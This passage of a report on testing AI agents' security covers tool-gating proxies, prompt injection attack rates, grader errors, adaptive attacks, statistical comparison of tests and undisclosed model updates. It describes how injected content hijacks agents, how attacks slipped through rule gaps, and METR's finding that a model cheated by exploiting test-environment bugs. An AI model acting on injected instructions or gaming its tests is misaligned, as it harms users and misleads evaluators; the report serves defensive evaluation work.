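Yin's testbed is small, and its defences are simple. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller design, a proxy that sits between an agent and its tools. The platform attaches the agent's identity to each call, so the model can't claim to be a different agent. The proxy translates the call into an action on particular records and fields, then applies its rules to refuse the call, hold it for an outside decision or permit it. The proxy can narrow a permitted query before it reaches the database, and it removes forbidden records and fields from the reply before the model reads it. The data owner sets the maximum access, which the agent's builder can reduce but not extend.

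The experiment used 71 tasks in imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two common workplace systems. Millstone and colleagues fixed the tasks, rules, prompts and scoring in advance. They ran every task three times in each of 17 conditions, each pairing one model with one set of defences, for 3,621 planned runs. A run failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through. With a prompt containing six data-handling rules, 57.6% of runs failed, and adding the proxy reduced this to 0.2%. When each family of related tasks counts equally, the reduction is 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

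Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini ran behind the same proxy and rules. In this main comparison, no protected data reached any of them and no forbidden change went through, as expected from the argument when the model changes. The prompt alone cut exact disclosures in the final answer from 27.5% to 3.7% of runs, mostly because the models withheld data they had already received. Protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of runs, compared with 55.1% without the prompt.

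The proxy also lowered the share of tasks fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because 12 of the 71 tasks required something the rules block or hold. Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda Data, which has a production version of the system. A fault in the imitation software affected 116 runs, but excluding them changes the reduction only slightly, to 40.5 points.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that ties each approval to one exact request. In its example, an agent reads an invoice and sends it to an approver. A gateway stores the invoice and gives the model a reference number and a short summary. When the model proposes to send the invoice, the gateway computes a cryptographic digest of everything that determines the effect, including the recipient, the channel and the version of the invoice. A policy engine approves that digest. A separate executor, the only component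 that can reach the email service, recomputes the digest and sends the message only if the two match. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after approval, the digest changes and the executor does not send the message.

Ma and Schmid ran 2,000 attacks from Agent Security Bench, another public benchmark, on each of five models protected by SecureClaw, and none succeeded. On the four models they also tested without SecureClaw, the same attacks succeeded between 49.8% and 91.7% of the time. The share of tasks completed with SecureClaw varied by model, from 83.6% to 94.2%.

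They also write that variation in a hosted model affects security much less than usefulness, but they are describing repeated runs of the same model. In three runs on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, no attack succeeded, while completion of the Slack tasks ranged from 48.6% to 57.1%. The five-model test shows a similar pattern when the model changes, though only on one benchmark.

SecureClaw's nearest equivalent to E2 is a set of 25 tampered requests that Ma and Schmid submitted to the executor. The executor refused all 25 and accepted four legitimate ones. This result doesn't depend on how a model behaves, so a company could keep it after changing the model.

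### Harm within the rules

A rule covers only the actions its author foresaw, and a different model may use the gaps differently. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 156 attacks on each of two models behind several defences. The table shows how often the attacker achieved their goal.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Protective prompt | 65% | 55% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% |
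| Strict checks on each call's arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Permission only for what the user's task needs | 1.3% | 7.7% |

The last three defences are enforced controls, yet attacks succeeded more often against all three when the agent used the larger model. The rules were the same for both models, but the larger model proposed the attacker's action more often, and the rules allowed some of those actions. An attack success rate measured behind an enforced control is therefore evidence about a particular model, as E1 is, and only the guarantee that certain actions are impossible still holds after the model is replaced.

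Under the strictest defence, attacks succeeded on only one of the 13 tasks, in which the agent put a false statement into a report it was allowed to write. The smaller model did this in 2 of 12 attempts and the larger model in all 12. The scoring required the attacker's exact phrase, so it may have missed attempts in which the smaller model garbled it. Both models are also small by current standards, and the attacks were fixed in advance.

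SecureClaw had a similar weakness. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 31.5% to 0.64%, and the four attacks that still succeeded all used permitted actions, for example with a recipient the attacker had chosen. In Millstone and colleagues' study, the model's final answer contained a protected email address it had never received in four of the 1,065 runs behind the full proxy. The model had inferred the address from a person's name and the company's usual format. A more capable model would presumably be better at such inferences.

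Company A's limit permits ten payments of $4,900 each, $49,000 in total, and E2 would still be true. If the old model never split a payment, Company A may not have noticed that it has no limit on the total. Company B's agent can edit supplier records, so a hijacked agent could replace a supplier's account number. The payment for that supplier's next genuine invoice would then go to the attacker without breaking any payment limit.

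### What to recheck when tools, policy or context change

All three attacks that got past Yin's gate and checks on AgentDojo's banking tasks changed the user's password. The gate treated a password change as high-risk, but its rule compared the recipient with a list of approved accounts. A password change has no recipient, so the rule let it through. The rule also looked for fields with names such as "recipient" and "email", while AgentDojo's email tool uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so it never checked an email's recipients. Yin accurately describes the password attacks as outside the domain that the defence covers, but a guarantee that excludes each gap once someone finds it is not much use to a company attacked through that gap.

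One remedy is to refuse any high-risk call in which the rule finds no target it can check. When Yin tried this on AgentDojo's travel tasks, no attack through a tool succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% with the original gate to 54.6%.

After a tool changes, A should check whether the agent has gained a new way to cause the same effect, and whether the rules still cover every field that determines the effect. SecureClaw's digest likewise protects only the fields its designers included. Its gateway also has to recognise which fields are confidential. When Ma and Schmid made it miss 1% of those fields at random, protected values leaked in 18 of 496 attacked scenarios. At 20%, they leaked in 85.

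Millstone and colleagues call the description of a tool's fields "security state", which needs an owner and a review whenever the fields or their meaning change. Often no such description exists. They cite a 2026 survey in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers declared what their output would contain. Someone would have to write and maintain descriptions for the rest.

A tool's code can also change while its fields stay the same. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, and found that permissions already granted to a tool can persist after its code changes. Checking the agent's calls doesn't control what the new code does when it runs. A therefore has to review the update or restrict what the tool's process can reach.

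A policy change may replace the rule that E2 tested. If A's finance director raises the limit to $8,000, A needs to repeat E2 with requests just above and just below the new limit. If A removes a rule or adds an exception, it also needs to recheck what the remaining rules permit. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully compromised model behind their strictest defence and scored the harm from 0 to 10. The average score rose from 0.69 with every rule in place to 1.62 when each rule had a one-in-five chance of being absent. Their severity scale is an assumption, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

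Changes in the operating context matter when a rule relies on data from it. Yin's list of approved accounts came from the benchmark's files, so the gate blocked a user's genuine request to pay a new landlord. In AgentDojo, the landlord has the attacker's account number by design, so no fixed list could have both allowed the rent and stopped the attack. A real company is more likely to have an out-of-date list, or one that the agent itself can edit. When the context changes, A should check whether the data its rules use is still correct and who can write to it.

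### Human approval

The enforced pause in E4 still applies after the model is replaced, because the software still holds every payment above $1,000. But the approvers caught 34 of 40 planted errors when reviewing the previous model's requests, and their result may depend on how many requests they handled and how those were written. A new model that submits twice as many payments, or explains them more persuasively, could change that result even if the approval software stays the same.

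People can be much less reliable than A's approvers were in E4. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach? (2026)* describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to allow actions that went beyond the agent's task. Participants who judged actions case by case approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40%), while those who had first written their own permission rules approved 133 of 199 (67%). The analysis was exploratory, and the second group saw only the actions their rules had referred to them, so writing rules may not have caused the difference.

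Workload is a likely reason for careless approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents' use of files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, which some did to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem (2026)* points out that a single click on "always allow" silently widens what the agent can do without review.

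A hijacked agent can also keep making requests. If A's approvers miss 15% of bad requests, as they did in E4, the chance that at least one of ten independent bad requests gets through is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, a compromised model with no control except human review always got a severe action approved eventually. Refusing everything after the first request in each session reduced the rate to 17.3%. The simulated reviewers follow assumed error rates, but the arithmetic applies to any approver who sometimes makes mistakes.

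### Which evidence survives which change

A mathematical proof can also remain valid after the model is replaced. *The LLMbda Calculus (2026)* defines a programming language for agents and proves limits on how information can flow through any agent written in it. Lean, a program for checking proofs, has verified the result. Changing the model doesn't affect this proof, but a harness written in a different language would need its own.

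The table ranks such a proof and A's four pieces of evidence by which changes leave them valid. "Check" means finding out whether the change affected anything the evidence relies on, and "repeat" means running the test or proof again. The entries are inferences from the argument and experiments above, and none of the experiments varied all five components.

| Evidence | Model | Harness | Tools | Policy | Operating context |
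|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test of a server-side limit (E2) | Holds | Holds | Check | Repeat | Check |
| Audit of logs written by software (E3) | Holds | Repeat | Check | Holds | Check |
| Machine-checked proof about a harness | Holds | Repeat | Check | Check | Check |
| Test of human approval (E4) | Check | Check | Check | Repeat | Repeat |
| Injection test of the whole deployment (E1) | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

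## When are two test results comparable?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates, such as Company A's 3% and Company B's 1%. The tests must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each test must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity). In the paper's medical analogy, it would make no sense to compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part.

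For A and B, six things need to match: the attacks, the attackers' effort and freedom to adapt, the number of attempts, the definition of success, the grader that applies it, and how much ordinary work the agent still does. To compare models alone, the harness and test format also need to match, as Gringras's results showed.

### Counting attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues' examples are jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a chatbot do something its developer has forbidden. One published comparison gave two jailbreaking methods success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. For the first method, the researchers had sampled 392 responses to each request and graded the most promising one. For the second, they had sampled a single response. If one response is harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful response in k independent tries is

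1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 392, this is 98%. The rates therefore don't show which method works better per attempt.

To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model 160 unmodified requests, 50 times each, at a high randomness setting. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods scored 88% on this model, though with a different grader. Llama 2 is an old model, but repeating a request raises the chance of at least one success on any model that sometimes complies with it.

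The same formula applies to E1. If each of A's 200 emails has a 3% chance of hijacking the agent each time it is sent, about 26% of them would succeed at least once in ten tries. If six emails always work and the other 194 never do, the figure stays at 3%. A single run of E1 can't distinguish these cases, so A should report how often it sent each email and what happened each time.

The choice of denominator can matter as much. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. The 464 participants attacked agents built on 13 models. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate is 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues report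 the rate per attempt, but a company that logged only the judged submissions would report a rate four times as high from the same attacks.

### What counts as a success

In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the reply conditions in about 53% of those, for an overall attack success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall rate of 0.5% and met the reply conditions in 23.7% of the cases where it took the action, so it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is therefore 17 times Opus's under the competition's definition, but about eight times Opus's if only the harmful action counts. A's E1 counts every payment to the attacker, whether or not the agent mentions it, so A can't compare its 3%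 directly with the competition's rates.

A grading rule can change a result even more than this. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. METR calculated the time horizon under three grading rules.

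| How the rule treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the doubtful runs was not neutral, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

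METR was measuring capability, but security testers face the same choice. Suppose that, besides the six successes in E1, the agent tried to pay the attacker ten more times but got the account number wrong. The attack success rate is 3% if A counts these attempts as failed attacks, 3.2% if it discards them, and 8% if it counts them as successes. A and B need to agree on how to count such attempts before they see the results.

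### When the grader is wrong

In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own earlier experiment, which gave agents built on four small open models either clean tool descriptions or poisoned ones containing hidden instructions to forward data. They found that the grader's labels depended partly on which descriptions the agent had received. The grader could label a run as an attack only if a flag was set, and the flag was set whenever the descriptions were poisoned and the run wasn't part of a separate set of usefulness tests. When the flag was set, the grader could label an agent's use of two tools a successful attack even if the user had asked for exactly those two actions.

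In the original results, attacks seemed to happen only with poisoned descriptions. Ahmed and Abbas then regraded the 180 distinct requests using only what the agent had done and what the user had authorised. Of the 70 cases labelled as attack successes or hijack attempts, 58 were ordinary, authorised work. Three real transfers of protected data and one case of unauthorised forwarding remained, all with the model Qwen2.5-7B.

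The audit also found that the experiment's records assigned each run to a family of attack texts, but the software never inserted those texts into the model's input. Runs labelled with different defences had identical prompts and outputs, so the experiment could not show whether any defence worked. The code had passed its tests, one of which contained the same mistaken assumption as the grader.

Ahmed and Abbas propose a relabelling test to catch this kind of error. The tester regrades the same record of the agent's behaviour after changing only the label that says whether the agent was under attack. If the grade changes, the grader is using the label. In their experiment, 31 results originally graded as attack successes lost that grade after relabelling. Company A could run this test on a few dozen payment logs. A grader can pass this test and still be wrong if it has a poor rule for what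 the user authorised.

A grader can also make different numbers of mistakes on different agents. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per attack, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right about 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures are consistent with the grader having a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and rates of 90% and 30% on the second.

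False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If A's true rate is 3% and its grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, the measured rate will be about 4.6%. A can avoid most of this error by checking which account received the money. If B instead uses a language model to grade the agent's transcripts, B needs people to check a sample of the model's decisions about B's own agent.

### Attackers who adapt

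Sending both agents the same 200 emails would match the attacks exactly, but a fixed set becomes less informative once developers have tuned models and defences to it. A filter tuned to the wording of those emails may still miss a new email with the same purpose.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much attack success rates can differ between fixed and adaptive attacks. The researchers tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks that adapt to each defence. An automated attack proposes a piece of text, scores the system's response, keeps the most promising candidates and varies them. For one model trained to resist injected instructions, this adaptive search raised the attack success rate from 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96%. For two defences that relied on prompting, the rate rose from as low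 as 1% to above 95%, and for most of the 12 it ended above 90%.

These rates don't estimate how often criminals would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks large computing budgets and chose whichever method seemed most promising for each defence. They also warn against comparing the 12 defences, since the benchmarks differed. A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker. Effort also mattered among the adaptive attacks. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of scenarios, while participants in a human competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

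The origin of a fixed set of attacks also affects the result. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and ran them again on every model. The 44 that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B never succeeded on Opus. The models' ranking also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the competition, but its rate on the fixed set (45%) was lower than that of Qwen3 VL (53%) or Nova 1 Premier (51%).

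A set of past successful attacks also favours a new model over the one originally attacked. The fixed set includes up to nine attacks that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of 41 scenarios, or at most 369, but none selected for working on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. Attacks in the set succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time. This selection can't explain the whole improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 attacks had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 36% of the remaining attacks must also have worked on it, compared with at most 19% on Gemini 3 Pro.

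The competition's attacks were new, but the participants chose which models to attack and for how long. Dziemian and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the differences in robustness, because most models had between 130 and 160 attackers and the ranking stayed largely stable. Still, three models couldn't process images, so they never faced the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 16.2%. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

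Gray Swan repeats the competition to keep the attacks current. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists later rounds running to August 2026, as well as a three-week contest against production agent harnesses. But the organisers planned new scenarios for every round, so a model's rate in one round isn't directly comparable with another model's rate in the next.

A can deal with this by running two tests. The first sends the same 200 emails to both the old and new versions, which shows whether a known attack has started working again. The second gives equally skilled attackers the same number of hours against each version, with the same information and freedom to adapt. This produces different emails for each version, but A can still compare the versions on each goal, such as getting a payment sent to a new account or a supplier record changed. If some of the same people attack both versions,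 A should vary which version they attack first, because they will learn from it.

### Changing one variable at a time

A difference between two test results is easier to explain when everything except the part under study is held fixed. *Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) applies this idea. An agent receives a frozen copy of an invented company's records and answers questions such as which former employees still have access to cloud services. The benchmark tests whether agents can do security work, not whether they resist attack, but its method would suit either purpose.

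Each release of the benchmark fixes the tasks, data and expected answers under one version number. To study a change, the tester reruns the same release with one variable altered, such as the model or the prompt. Time periods are counted back from a date stored with the data, so a question about accounts inactive for 90 days has the same correct answer whenever the test is run.

The grader also has to stay fixed. The benchmark uses two language models from different providers as judges, and Engelberg and colleagues regard scores as comparable only under the same judge configuration, because hosted judges change over time. If A changed one part of its agent and also upgraded its judge between two runs of E1, a difference in scores could come from either change. If A kept the old logs, it can regrade them with the new judge.

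Engelberg and colleagues describe the framework but report no scores for any agents. They acknowledge that replacing the invented company with a new one stops agents from memorising the answers but not from adapting to the fixed style of question.

The pinned test should also include the harmless tasks, because an agent that does nothing will resist every attack. In Yin's experiments, one pair of defences stopped all attacks but also stopped all 20 ordinary tasks. When Ahmed and Abbas tested Mistral-7B, all 45 requests ended in output that the test's software could not accept as valid tool use. A simple count would show no successful attacks, but the test did not measure whether the model would resist them. A should report every attack success rate together with the share of genuine invoices that the agent pays correctly.

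Official guidance covers only part of this question. CAISI's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, was open for comment until the end of March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents it as a step towards consistent practice in evaluating language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary and adds findings on the reliability of agents. A later guide by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly leaves out red-team tests and evaluations of agents, so it does not cover E1, which is a red-team test of an agent.

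### What zero successes can show

Suppose A sends 25 malicious emails and none succeeds. If the true attack success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^25. The upper end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which that chance falls to 2.5%. For n attempts, it is

upper bound = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

| Attempts, none successful | Upper bound on the true rate |
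|---|---|
| 25 | 13.7% |
| 60 | 6.0% |
| 200 | 1.8% |
| 368 | 1.0% |

A needs at least 122 attempts without a success to bring the upper bound below the 3% that it measured in E1.

These figures are numbers of independent attempts, and a large log may contain few of them. Ahmed and Abbas's experiment had 10,200 recorded runs, but they had turned off random sampling, so repeating a request reproduced the same output. The runs contained 180 distinct requests, based on 15 combinations of task and plan. If every run had resisted attack, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.04% for 10,200 attempts, 2.0% for 180 and 21.8% for 15. Ahmed and Abbas rightly decline to estimate a general attack rate from such a narrow set.

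For larger tests, NIST's report AI 800-3 recommends statistical models that estimate both a system's performance and the difficulty of each test item. In a simple version for E1, the log-odds of a successful attack would be the sum of one number for the agent and one for the email. The report distinguishes accuracy on the fixed items from accuracy on the wider population of items they represent. According to ExecutiveGov's account of the report, the two can differ and need separate calculations, and the models give more precise results only when correctly specified.

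NIST demonstrated the approach on 22 language models and three question-answering benchmarks. Applying it to attacks requires a further assumption, because benchmark questions can plausibly represent a population of similar questions, but an attacker will look for the email that works best.

### The same attacks on two agents

Suppose the insurer commissions a fair test of 200 attempts on each agent, and the attacker gets paid in 4 attempts (2%) on A's agent and 12 (6%) on B's. If the two tests used separate samples of emails, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.07, meaning that a difference at least this unlikely would arise about 7% of the time if both agents had the same true rate. The chi-squared test, a common approximation, gives p = 0.04. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the insurer would therefore find the difference significant with the chi-squared test but not with Fisher's.

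If both agents received the same 200 emails, the insurer can compare the results email by email.

| | B's agent paid the attacker | B's agent did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's agent paid the attacker | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A's agent did not | 10 | 186 | 196 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The 188 emails that had the same outcome on both agents don't show which is more vulnerable. Of the other 12, two succeeded only on A's agent and ten only on B's. If the agents were equally vulnerable, each of these 12 would be as likely to succeed on A's agent as on B's. The chance of two or fewer succeeding on A's would then be (1 + 12 + 66)/4,096, or 1.9%. Doubling this to allow for a difference in either direction gives the p-value of the exact McNemar's test, 0.039.

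The estimated difference is still four percentage points, but its approximate 95% interval now runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points. Pairing helps because some emails are more convincing than others and both agents received the same ones. How much it helps depends on how many emails worked on both agents. If all four emails that worked on A's agent had also worked on B's, p would be 0.008. If none had, p would be 0.077, about the same as with separate samples.

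### Equal totals, different failures

The same table can describe one agent before and after an update. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper on evaluating deployed language-model systems, propose a measure of how much a system's behaviour has drifted between version t and the next:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from those the system receives, and g gives the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing, passing the request to a person, or authorising an action. In practice, D is the share of test cases in a fixed set whose outcome changes.

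If A's new model again pays the attacker in 6 of 200 cases, but in response to six emails that failed before, the attack success rate stays at 3%. D is 12/200, or 6%, because six known attacks have stopped working and six others have started. Any filter or staff warning that A designed around the old six may not cover the new ones.

Some of this drift may be chance. If 12 of the emails each worked half the time and the rest never did, two runs of the same unchanged agent would average six successes each, and on average six emails would have different outcomes. D would then be about 3% without any update. Dziemian and colleagues saw this kind of variation when they reran successful attacks on the same models and many failed. A therefore needs to run E1 twice on the old version before the provider withdraws it, and compare the drift between those runs with the drift after the update.

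Abbas and colleagues present D as a way to find cases that need inspection, since a change in outcome may be an improvement. They also note that D misses changes within one type of outcome. If the old model paid the attacker $100 and the new one pays $5,000, both outcomes may count as "authorised a payment", in which case D is zero. The paper reports no measurements, so it offers no evidence about how much drift is normal.

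### Showing that two versions are equivalent

A usually hopes to show that an update made no important difference. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a small test will rarely detect one. If A sends 25 emails to each version and none succeeds on either, the results are identical, but the emails' true success rate on the new version could still be as high as 13.7%.

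Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the versions differ by an unacceptable amount unless the data show otherwise. Before testing, A sets a margin, which is the largest difference it would accept. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the versions and declares them equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against an equally large fall. If A cares only about a rise, it can use a non-inferiority test, which requires only the upper end of the interval to be below the margin.

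Suppose A chooses a margin of two percentage points and gets 6 successes in 200 from both versions. If the tests used separate samples of emails, the interval runs from about −2.8 to +2.8 points, so A has not shown equivalence. If they used the same emails, and two succeeded only on the old version and two only on the new, the interval is about ±1.6 points, so A has shown equivalence. Both intervals are rough because there are so few successes, and A should use an exact method for a close decision.

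With separate samples, A would need about 900 emails per version to have an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test when both true rates are 3%. If that is too expensive, A can accept a wider margin, but it should choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise it could see an interval ending at 2.8 points and then set the margin at three points so that the test passes.

The margin should reflect how much money is at stake. If each successful attack yields one payment at the limit, as assumed earlier, a difference of two percentage points changes the expected loss per attempt by $100 at A's limit of $5,000 and by $400 at B's limit of $20,000. The insurer might therefore accept a two-point margin for A but insist on half a point for B. Testing B to that margin would take roughly 16 times as many emails as testing A, assuming the same attack rate.

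### Choosing what to test among 243 configurations

If each of the five components has three versions, changing one component at a time from a fixed starting point takes only eleven tests, but none of them combines two new versions. Untested combinations matter because one component's effect can depend on another. Leong's system prompt, for example, protected only one of two models.

Software testers have a standard way to cover combinations without running them all. In a pairwise design, every version of each component appears at least once with every version of every other component. The five components form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of versions, which makes 90 combinations to cover. A single test covers ten of them, and eleven well-chosen tests cover all 90:

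| Test | Model | Harness | Tools | Policy | Operating context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Running E1 on these configurations takes 2,200 emails instead of 48,600. If A instead tests its agent at the start and after each of ten single updates, it also runs eleven tests but covers only 50 of the 90 combinations, because each update creates four new ones.

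The eleven tests cover 110 of the 270 possible combinations of three versions. For example, model 3, harness 2 and operating context 3 never appear together in the table. If that model follows hidden instructions only in very long threads, only that harness passes on whole threads, and only that operating context's mailbox contains long ones, all eleven tests will miss the problem. The smallest known design that covers all 270 combinations has 33 tests, or 6,600 emails, and covering every combination of four versions takes 81 tests.

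Pairwise designs also work best when a fault appears every time the versions that cause it are combined, as often happens in ordinary software. An injection test gives only a noisy estimate of a rate. With 6 successes in 200 attempts, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%, so a test that includes a moderately dangerous combination may still miss it. If A flags every configuration whose rate is significantly high at the 5% level, it has about a 43% chance of at least one false alarm in eleven independent tests of equally secure configurations. A high rate in one test also doesn't show which of its ten pairs is responsible, so A would then have to change one component at a time to find out.

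For agent security, this approach is still mostly a proposal. Leong, Gringras, and Wei and colleagues chose their combinations in other ways, so their experiments don't show how often a pairwise design would catch real failures. It also requires all the versions to be available at once. A can use it to choose among three harnesses a vendor currently offers, but not to test a model that its provider hasn't released.

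A can reduce the number of combinations to test by varying only the components that a piece of evidence depends on. E2 doesn't depend on the model or the harness, which leaves 27 combinations of tools, policy and operating context. Nine tests cover every pair of component values. Each E2 test takes 50 requests, so A could test all 27 combinations with 1,350 requests and no malicious emails.

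## How can anyone show that the system tested is the system running?

Company A can't attribute a change in its attack success rate to an update unless it knows which version of each component it tested and which it is running now. It can look up the version of its own harness, but for the model it has only a name in a settings file and the provider's assurance of what that name refers to.

A binding is a checkable link between a test result and the exact configuration that produced it. Without a binding, A could repeat E1 after every update it hears about and still couldn't show its insurer that the agent now paying invoices is the one that had the 3% attack success rate.

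### Why a model name is not enough

Providers offer two kinds of model name. A snapshot identifier refers to one fixed version, often by its date. An alias refers to whichever version the provider currently serves under that name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced one alias, "deepseek-chat", through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A company using that alias throughout would have switched models repeatedly without changing its code.

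A snapshot identifier also doesn't show that the system tested is the system running, because the model is only part of what answers a request. The provider may add a system prompt, screen inputs and outputs with classifiers (separate models that flag forbidden content), and route requests to different models or servers. It can change any of these without changing the model's name. Tools can also change under the same name. For example, the operator of A's supplier lookup can rewrite the tool description that the model reads. Abraham and Bucknall call a change "silent" if it affects behaviour and the provider doesn't disclose it with a named version and a date.

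One name can also cover different systems at different companies. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't, so the same GPT-5 snapshot can behave differently on each. If A bought the shared model from its developer and B bought it through a host, the insurer couldn't assume that the model row was the same for both.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

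Abraham and Bucknall measured how much an outsider can find out about such changes. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models through an API, the interface that other software uses to send requests. The 29 questions covered version names, changelogs, chatbots, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. They settled on the questions before scoring and relied on public documents and ordinary API access. They searched for counterexamples wherever all nine companies scored zero.

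One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the cited evidence, more than 270 entries, justified each score. The co-author didn't score the providers independently, so the study didn't measure how often two raters would have agreed.

Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, with a mean of 16.4 out of 37. The table shows the answers that matter most for binding.

| What an outsider could find | Providers, out of nine |
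|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented name that always refers to the same version | 5 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to trace a response to the evaluation of the version that produced it | 0 |

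Most of these companies publish safety results, but they don't publish how those results correspond to the service they offer. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't say which snapshot produced which result.

Anthropic is the only provider in the second-last row, and Abraham and Bucknall consider even that a partial success. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards, so not all of them describe the model that customers use.

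The last row contains a zero because a version name is only the provider's statement, even when an API returns a dated one with every response. Abraham and Bucknall found no public mechanism for checking that the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters), system prompt and classifiers match those of the evaluated system.

Abraham and Bucknall also assessed seven hosts, companies that serve models from several developers, on four further criteria. Six met three and Fireworks AI met two. Replicate went furthest, by identifying each version with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file does. They argue that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the host is serving an identical copy. This seems slightly too strong, because the hash shows which version the evaluator asked for, but the evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run it.

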